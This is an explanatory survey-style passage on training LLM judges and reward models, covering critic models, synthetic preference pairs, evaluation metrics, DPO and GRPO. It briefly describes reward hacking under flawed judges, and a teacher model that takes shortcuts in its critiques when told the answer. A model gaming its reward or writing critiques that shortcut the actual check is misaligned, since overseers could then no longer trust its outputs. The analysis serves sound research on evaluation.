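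Across seven tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge averaged 62.9% before training, 65.9% after training with rewards for verdicts alone, and 69.2% with the full method. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge, the averages were 63.1%, 67.4% and 70.3%. With the full method, 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had unreliable critiques, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the reward for key points. GPT-5.5 assessed reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones, so these percentages measure agreement with people more directly than the truth of the reasons.

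The human critiques raised accuracy only when the method extended them to other pairs and kept adjusting the lists. When the researchers used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4%, no better than with rewards for verdicts alone. When they stopped training the rubric generator after it had initially learned from the human critiques, the average was 66.7%.

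The better judge was also more useful for training. A 4-billion-parameter answering model scored 84.8 on a test of following explicit instructions. Training with the EnGRICH judge raised its score to 87.1, while training with the judge that had learned from verdicts alone lowered it to 83.7.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

OpenAI had earlier trained models to write critiques, hoping these would help people assess answers that were too difficult for them to judge alone. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), paid annotators wrote questions about short texts, summaries that answered the questions, and critiques of model-written summaries. One text describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary put the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique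 was that it should mention the game. The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate what the annotators had written. Each model learned to write summaries and critiques, decide whether a summary had a flaw, and decide whether a critique was helpful.

Annotators then looked for flaws in new summaries, either alone or with eight critiques suggested by the model. With suggestions, they found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Some of the extra flaws could have come from accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of these summaries considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra flaws were mostly real. But the task was not very hard for people, and the researchers told annotators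 to read only as much of the text as they needed. The result might not apply to work that people cannot assess even after careful reading.

Saunders and colleagues also compared the model's ability to produce, discriminate and criticise. They had it write two answers to a question and measured how good the selected answer was under each method:

- For production, they took an answer at random.
- For discrimination, they took the answer that the model considered less likely to have a flaw.
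- For criticism, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

Discrimination and criticism both beat random selection, except where the model could not do the task at all. Discrimination did better than criticism on summaries and logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. (A program took the place of the people on every task except the summaries.) On summaries, the advantage of discrimination over criticism did not shrink in larger models. Even large models may therefore detect that a summary is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model may instead have picked up on a writing style associated with flawed summaries.

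In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task, reviewing code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three model-written critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, by RLHF.

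The inserted bugs gave the contractors a known fault to look for. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether a critique has missed something serious. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better without a known bug as a reference.

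Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The reviewers made fewer comments than the models and did not always know the libraries used in the code.

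CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or add comments, their critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and had fewer false reports.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it objected to an answer, a person who read the critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The rates differ partly because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out. Singling out answers is useful in itself, since it directs people to those most worth rechecking. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the corrected data would produce a better answering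 model.

Later work on critics has relied less on people. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* trained a critic without human supervision, using rewards based on revised programs. The critic also helped models stronger than the one it had trained with. The method works for programs because tests can check the revised version, but it does not solve OpenAI's original problem of answers that nobody can check easily.

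### Measuring a judge

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer as the expert. Guessing gives 50%. Since some judges favour whichever answer comes first, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) presents each pair to text-writing judges in both orders and averages the results.

For longer lists, *IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs that the judge and the expert put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of four answers agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

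A judge of single answers should be measured on both kinds of error. *OSReward* (2026), a test for judges of computer-use tasks, reports the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts and the share of failed attempts that it rejects. Their average, the balanced accuracy, is only 50% for a judge that always returns the same verdict.

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often experts agree with it. For example, when it gives an answer a 75% chance of being the better one, experts prefer that answer about 75% of the time. Two judges can pick the same winners, and so have the same pairwise accuracy, even if one gives those winners a 73% chance and the other gives them 98%. This difference matters when training uses the size of the judge's scores as well as the ranking.

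The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the tests that Li, Wang and colleagues used. RewardBench 2 covers a range of tasks, RM-Bench tests whether differences in style mislead a judge, and WQ-Arena compares pieces of writing. The numbers in the models' names are parameter counts in billions.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRRM-14B | 72.7 | 82.7 | 56.8 |
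| CE-RM-4B | 70.8 | 79.5 | 52.8 |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.3 | 81.1 | 58.9 |
| EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | 65.4 | 75.1 | 61.2 |
| EnGRICH, Gemma3-12B | 59.9 | 74.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no judge training | 52.3 | 69.9 | 55.5 |

No judge in the table is best on every test. CE-RM-4B beats both EnGRICH judges on the first two tests but does little better than guessing on writing. Since the judges had different training data, the table does not show which method is best.

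Small specialised judges can match larger general models on some of these tests. *Long-form RewardBench* lists GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, at 72.3 on RewardBench 2, about the same as UniRRM-14B. Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5 for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. None of these comparisons includes the strongest closed models of 2026, which may well be better judges.

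### How often experts agree

A judge cannot match every expert when the experts disagree. The best-documented example is HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check these decisions, HealthBench's developers compared them with 60,896 decisions by physicians on 34 widely shared criteria. Two physicians usually graded each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

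The developers measured agreement with macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of cases that both graders mark as met, divided by the total number of "met" verdicts from the two graders. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is useful here because physicians marked 77% of cases as met. A grader that marked every case as met would match 77% of their decisions, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

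GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from a new run on 3,000 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, note that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time. They suggest that its score mainly reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a weakness of the model.

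Agreeing with doctors as well as they agree with one another is a respectable result, but a judge could score higher. If every case had exactly two graders, one physician would predict another's decisions with a macro F1 of about 0.68, close to GPT-4.1's score. A judge that was right whenever both physicians agreed would reach roughly 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how it decided the cases where they disagreed.

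Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13% where there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference. The choice of physicians also mattered little, since differences in their general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions. More complete conversations would therefore probably reduce disagreement more than choosing different physicians, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

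Other checks have been less favourable to the model graders. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) re-examined a small sample of 52 HealthBench cases and found that model graders working in English agreed with physicians less closely (F1 of 0.667 to 0.674) than physicians agreed with one another (0.728).

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a pass mark for its model grader. Three senior physicians grade the same answers, and the researchers score each physician against the joint verdict of the other two. A fourth physician decides where those two disagree. The model grader passes if its macro F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with fewer test cases, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

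## Training a judge on synthetic judgements

Expert judgements are expensive, and experts often disagree. Developers can avoid both problems by building pairs of answers in which they already have good reason to think one is worse. A judge can then train on those pairs as it would on an expert's comparisons.

### Knowing the verdict in advance

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs by altering the question. A model first answers the original question. It then writes a closely related question that asks for something different, and answers that one well. The second answer should be a poor reply to the original question, however well written it is.

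For the soft-boiled egg, the steps could look like this:

1. The question is "How long should I boil an egg to keep the yolk soft?" The model recommends six to seven minutes in boiling water, then cold water to stop the cooking.
2. The model changes the question to "How long should I boil an egg for slicing into a salad?"
3. It answers the new question with eleven to twelve minutes in boiling water, then cold water so that the shell comes off easily.
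4. A program drops the new question, puts both answers under the original one in random order, and labels the six-minute answer as better.

The two answers are about equally long, clear and confident, so style won't help the judge. It has to detect that eleven minutes would give a hard yolk.

The label is probably right, but not guaranteed to be. If the altered question had been about an egg for dipping toast into, the answer to it might have suited the original question just as well. If the model was wrong about how long a soft yolk takes, the label would still mark its answer as better.

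An answer key gives more reliable labels. A model answers a maths problem several times, a program checks each final result against the key, and a right answer and a wrong one form a pair. The wrong answers are also real mistakes made by a model. But the method needs questions with a key, and an answer can reach the right result through faulty working.

A developer can also have a stronger model, often called a teacher, judge the answers. This works for any question, but the labels are only as good as the teacher's judgement.

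### The Self-Taught Evaluator

Wang and colleagues, at Meta, used altered questions to train Llama 3 70B as a judge. They started with 20,582 questions that people had put to a chatbot and that a model had classified as reasoning questions. Mixtral, another open model, wrote both answers to each. Training then repeated these steps:

1. A judge assesses each pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.
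2. A program removes the assessments with a wrong verdict and keeps one of the others at random. If every verdict is wrong, it drops the pair.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original Llama 3 on the assessments that remain, with equal numbers of verdicts for the first and the second answer.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the judge for the next round.

Mixtral wrote the assessments for the first round, and the Llama judge wrote them from then on. Wang and colleagues expected a better judge to reach the right verdict on more pairs, which would add harder examples to the training data in each round.

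The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of judges, rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure run on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, produced a better judge after one round (85.6%) but a slightly worse one after four (87.0%, against 87.7% for the synthetic labels). Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round brought no clear benefit over human labels alone.

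The gains on RewardBench were uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on difficult chat questions and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety questions. On reasoning questions it rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although all the training questions came from the reasoning category. The judge that learned from human labels reached 85.1% on reasoning after four rounds. One plausible explanation is that altered questions mainly teach a judge to check whether an answer does what the question asked, and less how to find errors in an argument.

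### J1: rewarding the verdict

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the altered questions but replaced repeated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Its training data, also from Meta, consists of 17,000 everyday questions, with answer pairs made by altering the question, and 5,000 competition maths problems, with answer pairs labelled using an answer key. A request for advice has no answer key, but once its two answers are labelled, a program can check the judge's verdict as it would for a maths problem, so the judge can train on subjective and checkable questions in the same way.

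The judge reads a pair of answers, reasons in writing and names the better one. It does this five times per pair, and training uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge sees no examples of how to reason. During training it came to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the two answers for errors, although its instructions had suggested the first two.

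A judge that always picks the first answer would get the reward half the time. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair in both orders. They also tested a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Under this reward, a judge that always picks the first answer gets 0, and a judge that guesses randomly gets 1 a quarter of the time instead of half.

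On a test with answer keys, the stricter reward reduced how often the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, from 36.8% of pairs to 28.7%. The judge was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs, up from 39.1%, but its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. The main J1 models do not use this reward and rely only on training with both orders.

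Another way to remove the effect of order is to show the judge one answer at a time. Training it this way would normally require a correct score for each answer, which the pairs don't provide. Whitehouse and colleagues instead had the judge score the two answers separately, from 0 to 10, and rewarded both attempts if the better answer got the higher score. If the six-minute answer gets 7.5 and the eleven-minute answer gets 4, both attempts earn a reward of 1. Scores of 9 and 8 would earn the same reward, so the judge learns to rank answers but not what a particular score should mean.

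On the test with answer keys, this 8-billion-parameter judge scored the right answer higher in 53.8% of pairs and gave equal scores in 9.4%. Without the ties, it was right 59% of the time, almost exactly as often as the judge of pairs in one order. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that scoring separately works better, because the judge of pairs was right in both orders only 43.9% of the time. But that figure isn't directly comparable with the 53.8%, since guessing gives about 25% on the both-orders measure and about 50% on the other. The single-answer judge's practical advantage is that it gives each answer its own score, which reinforcement learning can use directly.

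Averaging several scores removes many of the ties. The single-answer judge with 70 billion parameters agreed with human preferences on 50.6% of pairs when it scored each answer once, and on 65.1% when the researchers averaged 32 scores per answer.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the main J1 models, which judge pairs of answers. PPE is a large test with one part based on the votes of chatbot users and another on answer keys. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs written by GPT-4o, and a judge gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the answers in both orders. RM-Bench tests for subtle errors and for the influence of style.

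| Judge | PPE, human votes | PPE, answer keys | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no judge training | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | 65.7 | 71.3 | 87.1 | 80.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

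Training improved J1's scores at both sizes on every test. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from Meta, had learned from the same pairs through direct preference optimisation, whereas J1 used reinforcement learning. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored higher than EvalPlanner on the answer-key part of PPE (72.9% against 70.2%) but slightly lower on RewardBench (93.3% against 93.8%).

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scores higher than J1 on every test in the table except RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 is better than R1 on questions without a checkable answer, citing its scores on the difficult chat (90.1% against 83.6%) and safety (91.9% against 86.4%) parts of RewardBench. But R1 leads by 1.7 points on the human votes in PPE, which also concern subjective preferences. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of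 each J1 model to report, which may inflate J1's results on that test.

### Criteria for each question

J1 learns how to judge during training, but it does not have to state its criteria before applying them. DeepSeek's method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, adds this step. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to write principles suited to the question, critique every answer by them, and then score each answer from 1 to 10. The same format works for one answer, a pair or a longer list.

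The first experiment tested whether better principles would help. On difficult chat questions, an untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was right 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that were selected because they had led to the right verdict. This selection requires knowing the right verdict, so it would not be possible on new questions, but the result suggests that training a judge to write better principles is worthwhile.

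Training has two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model writes principles, critiques and scores, and the judge learns from the examples whose scores rank the best answer highest. For some examples, the researchers told the larger model which answer was best, and it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, the judge writes its own principles and critiques and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one.

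The labels for this judge are only partly synthetic. They come from existing preference datasets, some with human judgements, and from maths problems with an answer key. The method uses extra computation when judging by scoring the answers several times and adding up the scores. Suppose the judge gives one answer 7, 8, 7 and 8 over four attempts, and another 7, 7, 6 and 8. The first and last attempts are ties, but the totals of 30 and 28 separate the answers. Each attempt may also use different principles. A second, smaller training run produces a model that predicts which attempts are reliable, so that only the better half count towards the total.

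Across four benchmarks, the judge averaged 69.9% with a single deterministic assessment, 71.0% with the scores from 32 attempts added together, and 72.8% when only the more reliable half of those attempts counted. Without the principles, the single assessment averaged 67.5%. On the part of PPE that has answer keys, however, the judge reached 59.8%, compared with 66.7% for a score-only judge that Liu and colleagues trained on compatible data. They suggest that a judge that writes its assessment needs stronger reasoning to check such answers. Writing an assessment also takes much longer than giving only a score, which matters when reinforcement learning needs verdicts on many thousands of answers.

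### Checking every step

A single verdict on a long solution is weak evidence that the judge found the actual error. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, therefore trained ThinkPRM to check each step of a mathematical solution. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, check solutions from a dataset in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. The training data was 1,000 of its written checks, all of which matched the human marks on every step, used the required format and stayed under a length limit.

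The reasoning in these examples is synthetic, but the roughly 8,000 step labels used to filter it are human. A check is kept only if it matches the human label on every step. If it guesses on eight steps, it has a 1 in 256 chance of passing, compared with 1 in 2 for a single verdict. A check that approves every step, however, still passes whenever the solution has no errors. Khalifa and colleagues found that this filter produced a clearly better judge than one that checked only the verdict on the whole solution, even though it left 65,000 examples instead of 128,000.

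Before training, the reasoning models often failed as judges because they solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or gave no verdict that a program could read. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 checks fixed much of this, so some of the gain probably comes from fixing these failures rather than from better detection of errors.

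Even so, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on a test of finding the first error than a conventional step-by-step judge built on the same model and trained on about 712,000 human step labels. Training the largest version took four and a half hours on one graphics processor. Khalifa and colleagues also used the judges to choose among answers outside mathematics, where ThinkPRM led by 8 points on 86 physics problems and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. Those leads amount to only about seven physics problems and nine programming problems.

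ThinkPRM's scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, so they are a poor guide to how sure the judge should be. ThinkPRM is also more likely to reject a step if it has rejected an earlier one, whether or not the later step is wrong.

### Learning from a stronger model

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, relied more heavily on a teacher model. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote assessments to train judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each assessment set out what the user had asked for, the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, the teacher's reasoning and its verdict. The researchers considered older assessments by models such as ChatGPT unreliable, so they had the teacher rewrite them.

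The researchers kept only the assessments that agreed with the human label or answer key, where one existed. They also had the teacher choose between answers in contrasting styles according to a stated preference, such as for more detail, and used its choice as the label.

CompassJudger-2 also changes how the judge learns from each assessment. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the word that states the verdict like any other word, though everything depends on it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues use a separate loss for it:

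loss = max(0, γ − ln *p*(right verdict) + ln *p*(wrong verdict))

Here *p* is the probability the judge gives to each verdict. The loss falls to zero only when the right verdict's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by at least γ. The researchers set γ to 10, so the right verdict has to become about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. This pushes the judge towards extreme confidence, even on pairs where experts might disagree.

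Training with this loss raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, with most of the gain on one benchmark. Before it was trained as a judge, the model had averaged 57.3. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, averaged 71.9. The 32-billion-parameter judge's average rose from 70.9 to 73.3, but it got slightly worse on two of the four benchmarks.

One of those two was the researchers' own benchmark, which treats the majority verdict of three large models as correct. Combining models helps if their mistakes are independent. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would then produce a correct majority in about 90% of cases. But if the models share a preference for long answers, the majority verdict will reflect it, and a judge that copied the preference would score well.

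### Easy pairs and copied mistakes

In the training loop, a judge mostly compares answers that all try to answer the right question. Bad answers made by altering the question are different, because they may be true and well reasoned but don't answer the original question. A judge that catches one kind of error may not catch the other. GPT-4, for example, rejected all the irrelevant summaries but failed to reject subtly wrong ones.

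Wang and colleagues tried several sources of pairs, with one round of training on each. Pairs from maths problems with an answer key raised accuracy on reasoning by 4.5 points but didn't change it on difficult chat questions. Pairs from altered reasoning questions raised accuracy on difficult chat by 11.7 points and on reasoning by 3.1. This fits the idea that a judge learns to find the errors it has seen, but the topic matters too, since pairs from altered coding questions lowered accuracy on difficult chat by 3 points.

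Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original question. The resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, about three points lower than the judge trained using altered questions. Deliberately bad answers may be too easy to spot, though the team did not test that explanation.

J1's results are the best evidence that constructed pairs are hard enough to be useful. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved by 11 points on the difficult GPT-4o pairs in JudgeBench and by 13 on RM-Bench. Training on a mix of altered questions and real mathematical errors may have helped, but Whitehouse and colleagues did not train on each kind separately.

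Filtering does little to remove wrong labels. Suppose a pair is labelled wrongly, and the judge reaches the correct verdict in 80% of its attempts. Over 15 independent attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one verdict will match the wrong label. The Self-Taught Evaluator's filter would keep that attempt, and the judge would be trained on that attempt's mistaken reasoning.

A teacher's errors are harder to remove because the teacher tends to repeat them throughout the data. Checking its verdicts against an answer key catches errors only on questions that have a key, and it leaves the teacher's reasons unchecked. Zhang, Cao and colleagues warn that the teacher's assessments may still contain invented claims.

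### Agreement with people

The claim that synthetic labels can replace human ones depends on whether training on them makes judges agree with people more often. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the answer people preferred.

| Judge | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | MT-Bench | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | HelpSteer2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
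| J1, 8B | PPE, human votes | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| J1, 70B | PPE, human votes | 65.9 | 66.3 |

All four figures rose, two of them only slightly. The larger J1 model's 0.4-point gain could easily be chance, even on a test with 10,200 pairs. The same model gained 7.2 points on the part of PPE with answer keys. Synthetic training therefore seems to have made this judge better at recognising correct answers, but not much better at matching people's choices.

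That is not necessarily a failure of the judge. The votes come from users of a public chatbot site, who may prefer a confident wrong answer or simply disagree with one another, in which case a judge that pays more attention to correctness would gain little. The votes can't be used to decide which explanation is right, and assessments by qualified experts would be a better test.

Human labels may still help a judge predict human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter J1 was trained on 22,000 constructed pairs, and DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge on 237,000 pairs, some with human labels. J1 nearly matches DeepSeek's judge on RewardBench (85.7% against 86.0%) and on the part of PPE scored with an answer key (59.2% against 59.8%), but is further behind on the part scored with human votes (60.3% against 64.7%). The judges also differ in size and starting model, so the labels may not explain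 the larger gap.

RightDiff, the 2026 method that adds model-written reasons to existing preference labels, scored slightly higher than J1 on RM-Bench at the same model size (76.1% against 73.4%). A better starting model could explain a difference that small.

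## Turning verdicts into better answers

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to choose or revise an answer while the model is answering a question, or to change the model itself during training. A wrong verdict does more damage in some of these uses than in others. We can compare them using the judge from the filtering example, which accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an answering model that is right 40% of the time.

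### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires N answers and N verdicts for every question, for as long as the system is in use. Because the model does not change, a wrong verdict may give one user a worse answer but does not affect the next question.

With four answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one is right, so a perfect judge would pick a right answer 87% of the time. With the example judge, the program picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all four if the judge rejects them all, and its pick is right 61% of the time. More samples can raise this to at most 64%, the share of accepted answers that are right. A judge with finer scores might do better, but more samples also make it more likely that the judge will score a wrong answer too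 highly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, tested best-of-N using the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer as the score. Seven models wrote up to 50 answers to each question in six sets covering mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the most probable answer was always more accurate than drawing one at random, but not always more accurate than greedy decoding, the usual way to get a single answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases a larger N lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak at the task or because short answers tend to be more probable, which led the method to pick answers that skipped the working.

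### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

Developers can also do the sampling and judging once and train the model on the answers that pass, so that it should give such answers on the first try. Huang, Block and colleagues did this with two of their models, training each on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. For Phi3.5-Mini, the relative gains in accuracy over greedy decoding were 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. Typical gains are probably smaller, because these figures come from the best point in each training run and the researchers had picked combinations of model and task that did well in the best-of-N test.

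Accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, which only loses a training example. The example judge keeps half of all answers, so if the model learned to reproduce the filtered mix exactly, any answer the judge always accepts would become twice as common. A model that wrongly recommended twelve minutes for a soft-boiled egg 10% of the time could end up recommending it 20% of the time.

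### Training on preference pairs

Fine-tuning ignores the rejected answers. Preference pairs use them, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO comes from a formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old model, which maximises:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical. β sets the penalty per unit of drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the answering model may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

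In the model that maximises this formula, each answer's probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(reward/β)

This is the gentler reweighting that Song and colleagues used to measure the gap. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the share of right answers with the example judge rises from 40% to 51% when β is 1 and to 58% when β is 0.5. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 64%, the same as with a strict filter, and the judge's mistakes keep it from going higher.

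Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because that would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula instead. An answer's reward equals β ln(new probability / old probability) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

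loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))), where r = β ln(new probability / old probability)

Here r₁ is for the preferred answer and r₂ is for the other. Before training, both are zero and the loss is 0.69. When β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

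DPO needs a set of pairs and a frozen copy of the old model, but no separate reward model or new answers during training, so it takes much less computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, the pairs show the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and the model being trained may soon make different ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore collected new pairs in each round of their self-rewarding loop.

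To see how reliable pairs from an imperfect judge are, suppose the example judge assesses one right answer and one wrong answer separately, with independent errors.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | Correct order |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | Inverted order |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | No pair |
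| Rejected | Rejected | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | No pair |

The judge cannot separate the answers in 38% of cases. It puts about 90% of the rest in the correct order, which looks much better than the 64% of accepted answers that are right.

But this calculation assumes that every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, which the program can't ensure without an answer key. If it pairs accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question, only 54% of the pairs favor a right answer over a wrong one, and 6% favor a wrong answer over a right one. Another 10% contain two right answers, and 30% contain two wrong ones. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the update reinforces whatever else led the judge to accept one answer and reject the other, perhaps length or tone.

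A judge that filters well may be poor at making pairs. The strict judge that accepts 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones produces the same 64% when it filters. But when given one right and one wrong answer, it orders only 74% of the usable pairs correctly, because it rejects nearly all the right answers.

Like reward model training, DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

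### Using the verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the judge assesses new answers from the current model throughout training. The older standard method also trains a value model to predict how much reward to expect, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this extra model is typically as large as the answering model. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes it and compares each answer with others to the same question. Its standard form, as *Part I* (2025) gives it, also divides by the spread of the rewards:

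advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The program limits how much each update can change these probabilities and usually adds a drift penalty.

The table applies this to the four egg answers. In the last two columns, the judge lacks information about how long an egg takes to cook and scores the twelve-minute answer 4.8 instead of 2.

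| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score from mistaken judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six to seven minutes, then cold water | 4.7 | 1.48 | 4.7 | 0.86 |
| About six minutes | 3.0 | 0.24 | 3.0 | −0.24 |
| Twelve minutes, then cold water | 2.0 | −0.49 | 4.8 | 0.92 |
| It depends on the egg | 1.0 | −1.23 | 1.0 | −1.54 |

The one wrong score changes all four advantages. Training now raises the probability of the twelve-minute answer the most and lowers the probability of the short answer, which is correct and still scores 3.

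Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Scores of 7.9, 8, 8 and 8.1 give the same advantages as scores of 2, 5, 5 and 8. If a judge's scores vary by a tenth of a point between tries, that variation can affect training as much as a large difference in quality.

Self-judging has another weakness on hard questions. With an answer key, a question that the model always gets wrong does no harm. All the answers get the same reward, so only the drift penalty affects the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Given eight wrong answers, the example judge has a 94% chance of accepting some and rejecting others, and the model then learns from differences that have nothing to do with correctness. If the judge accepts one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.6. Reward hacking starts when the judge's errors recur from question to question.

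The most common version of GRPO also averages the update over the tokens in each answer. Lambert shows that this gives each token in a short answer more weight than each token in a long one. A long wrong answer is therefore penalised less per token than a short wrong one. *OR Else* (2026) mentions a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, designed to remove a bias towards longer answers.

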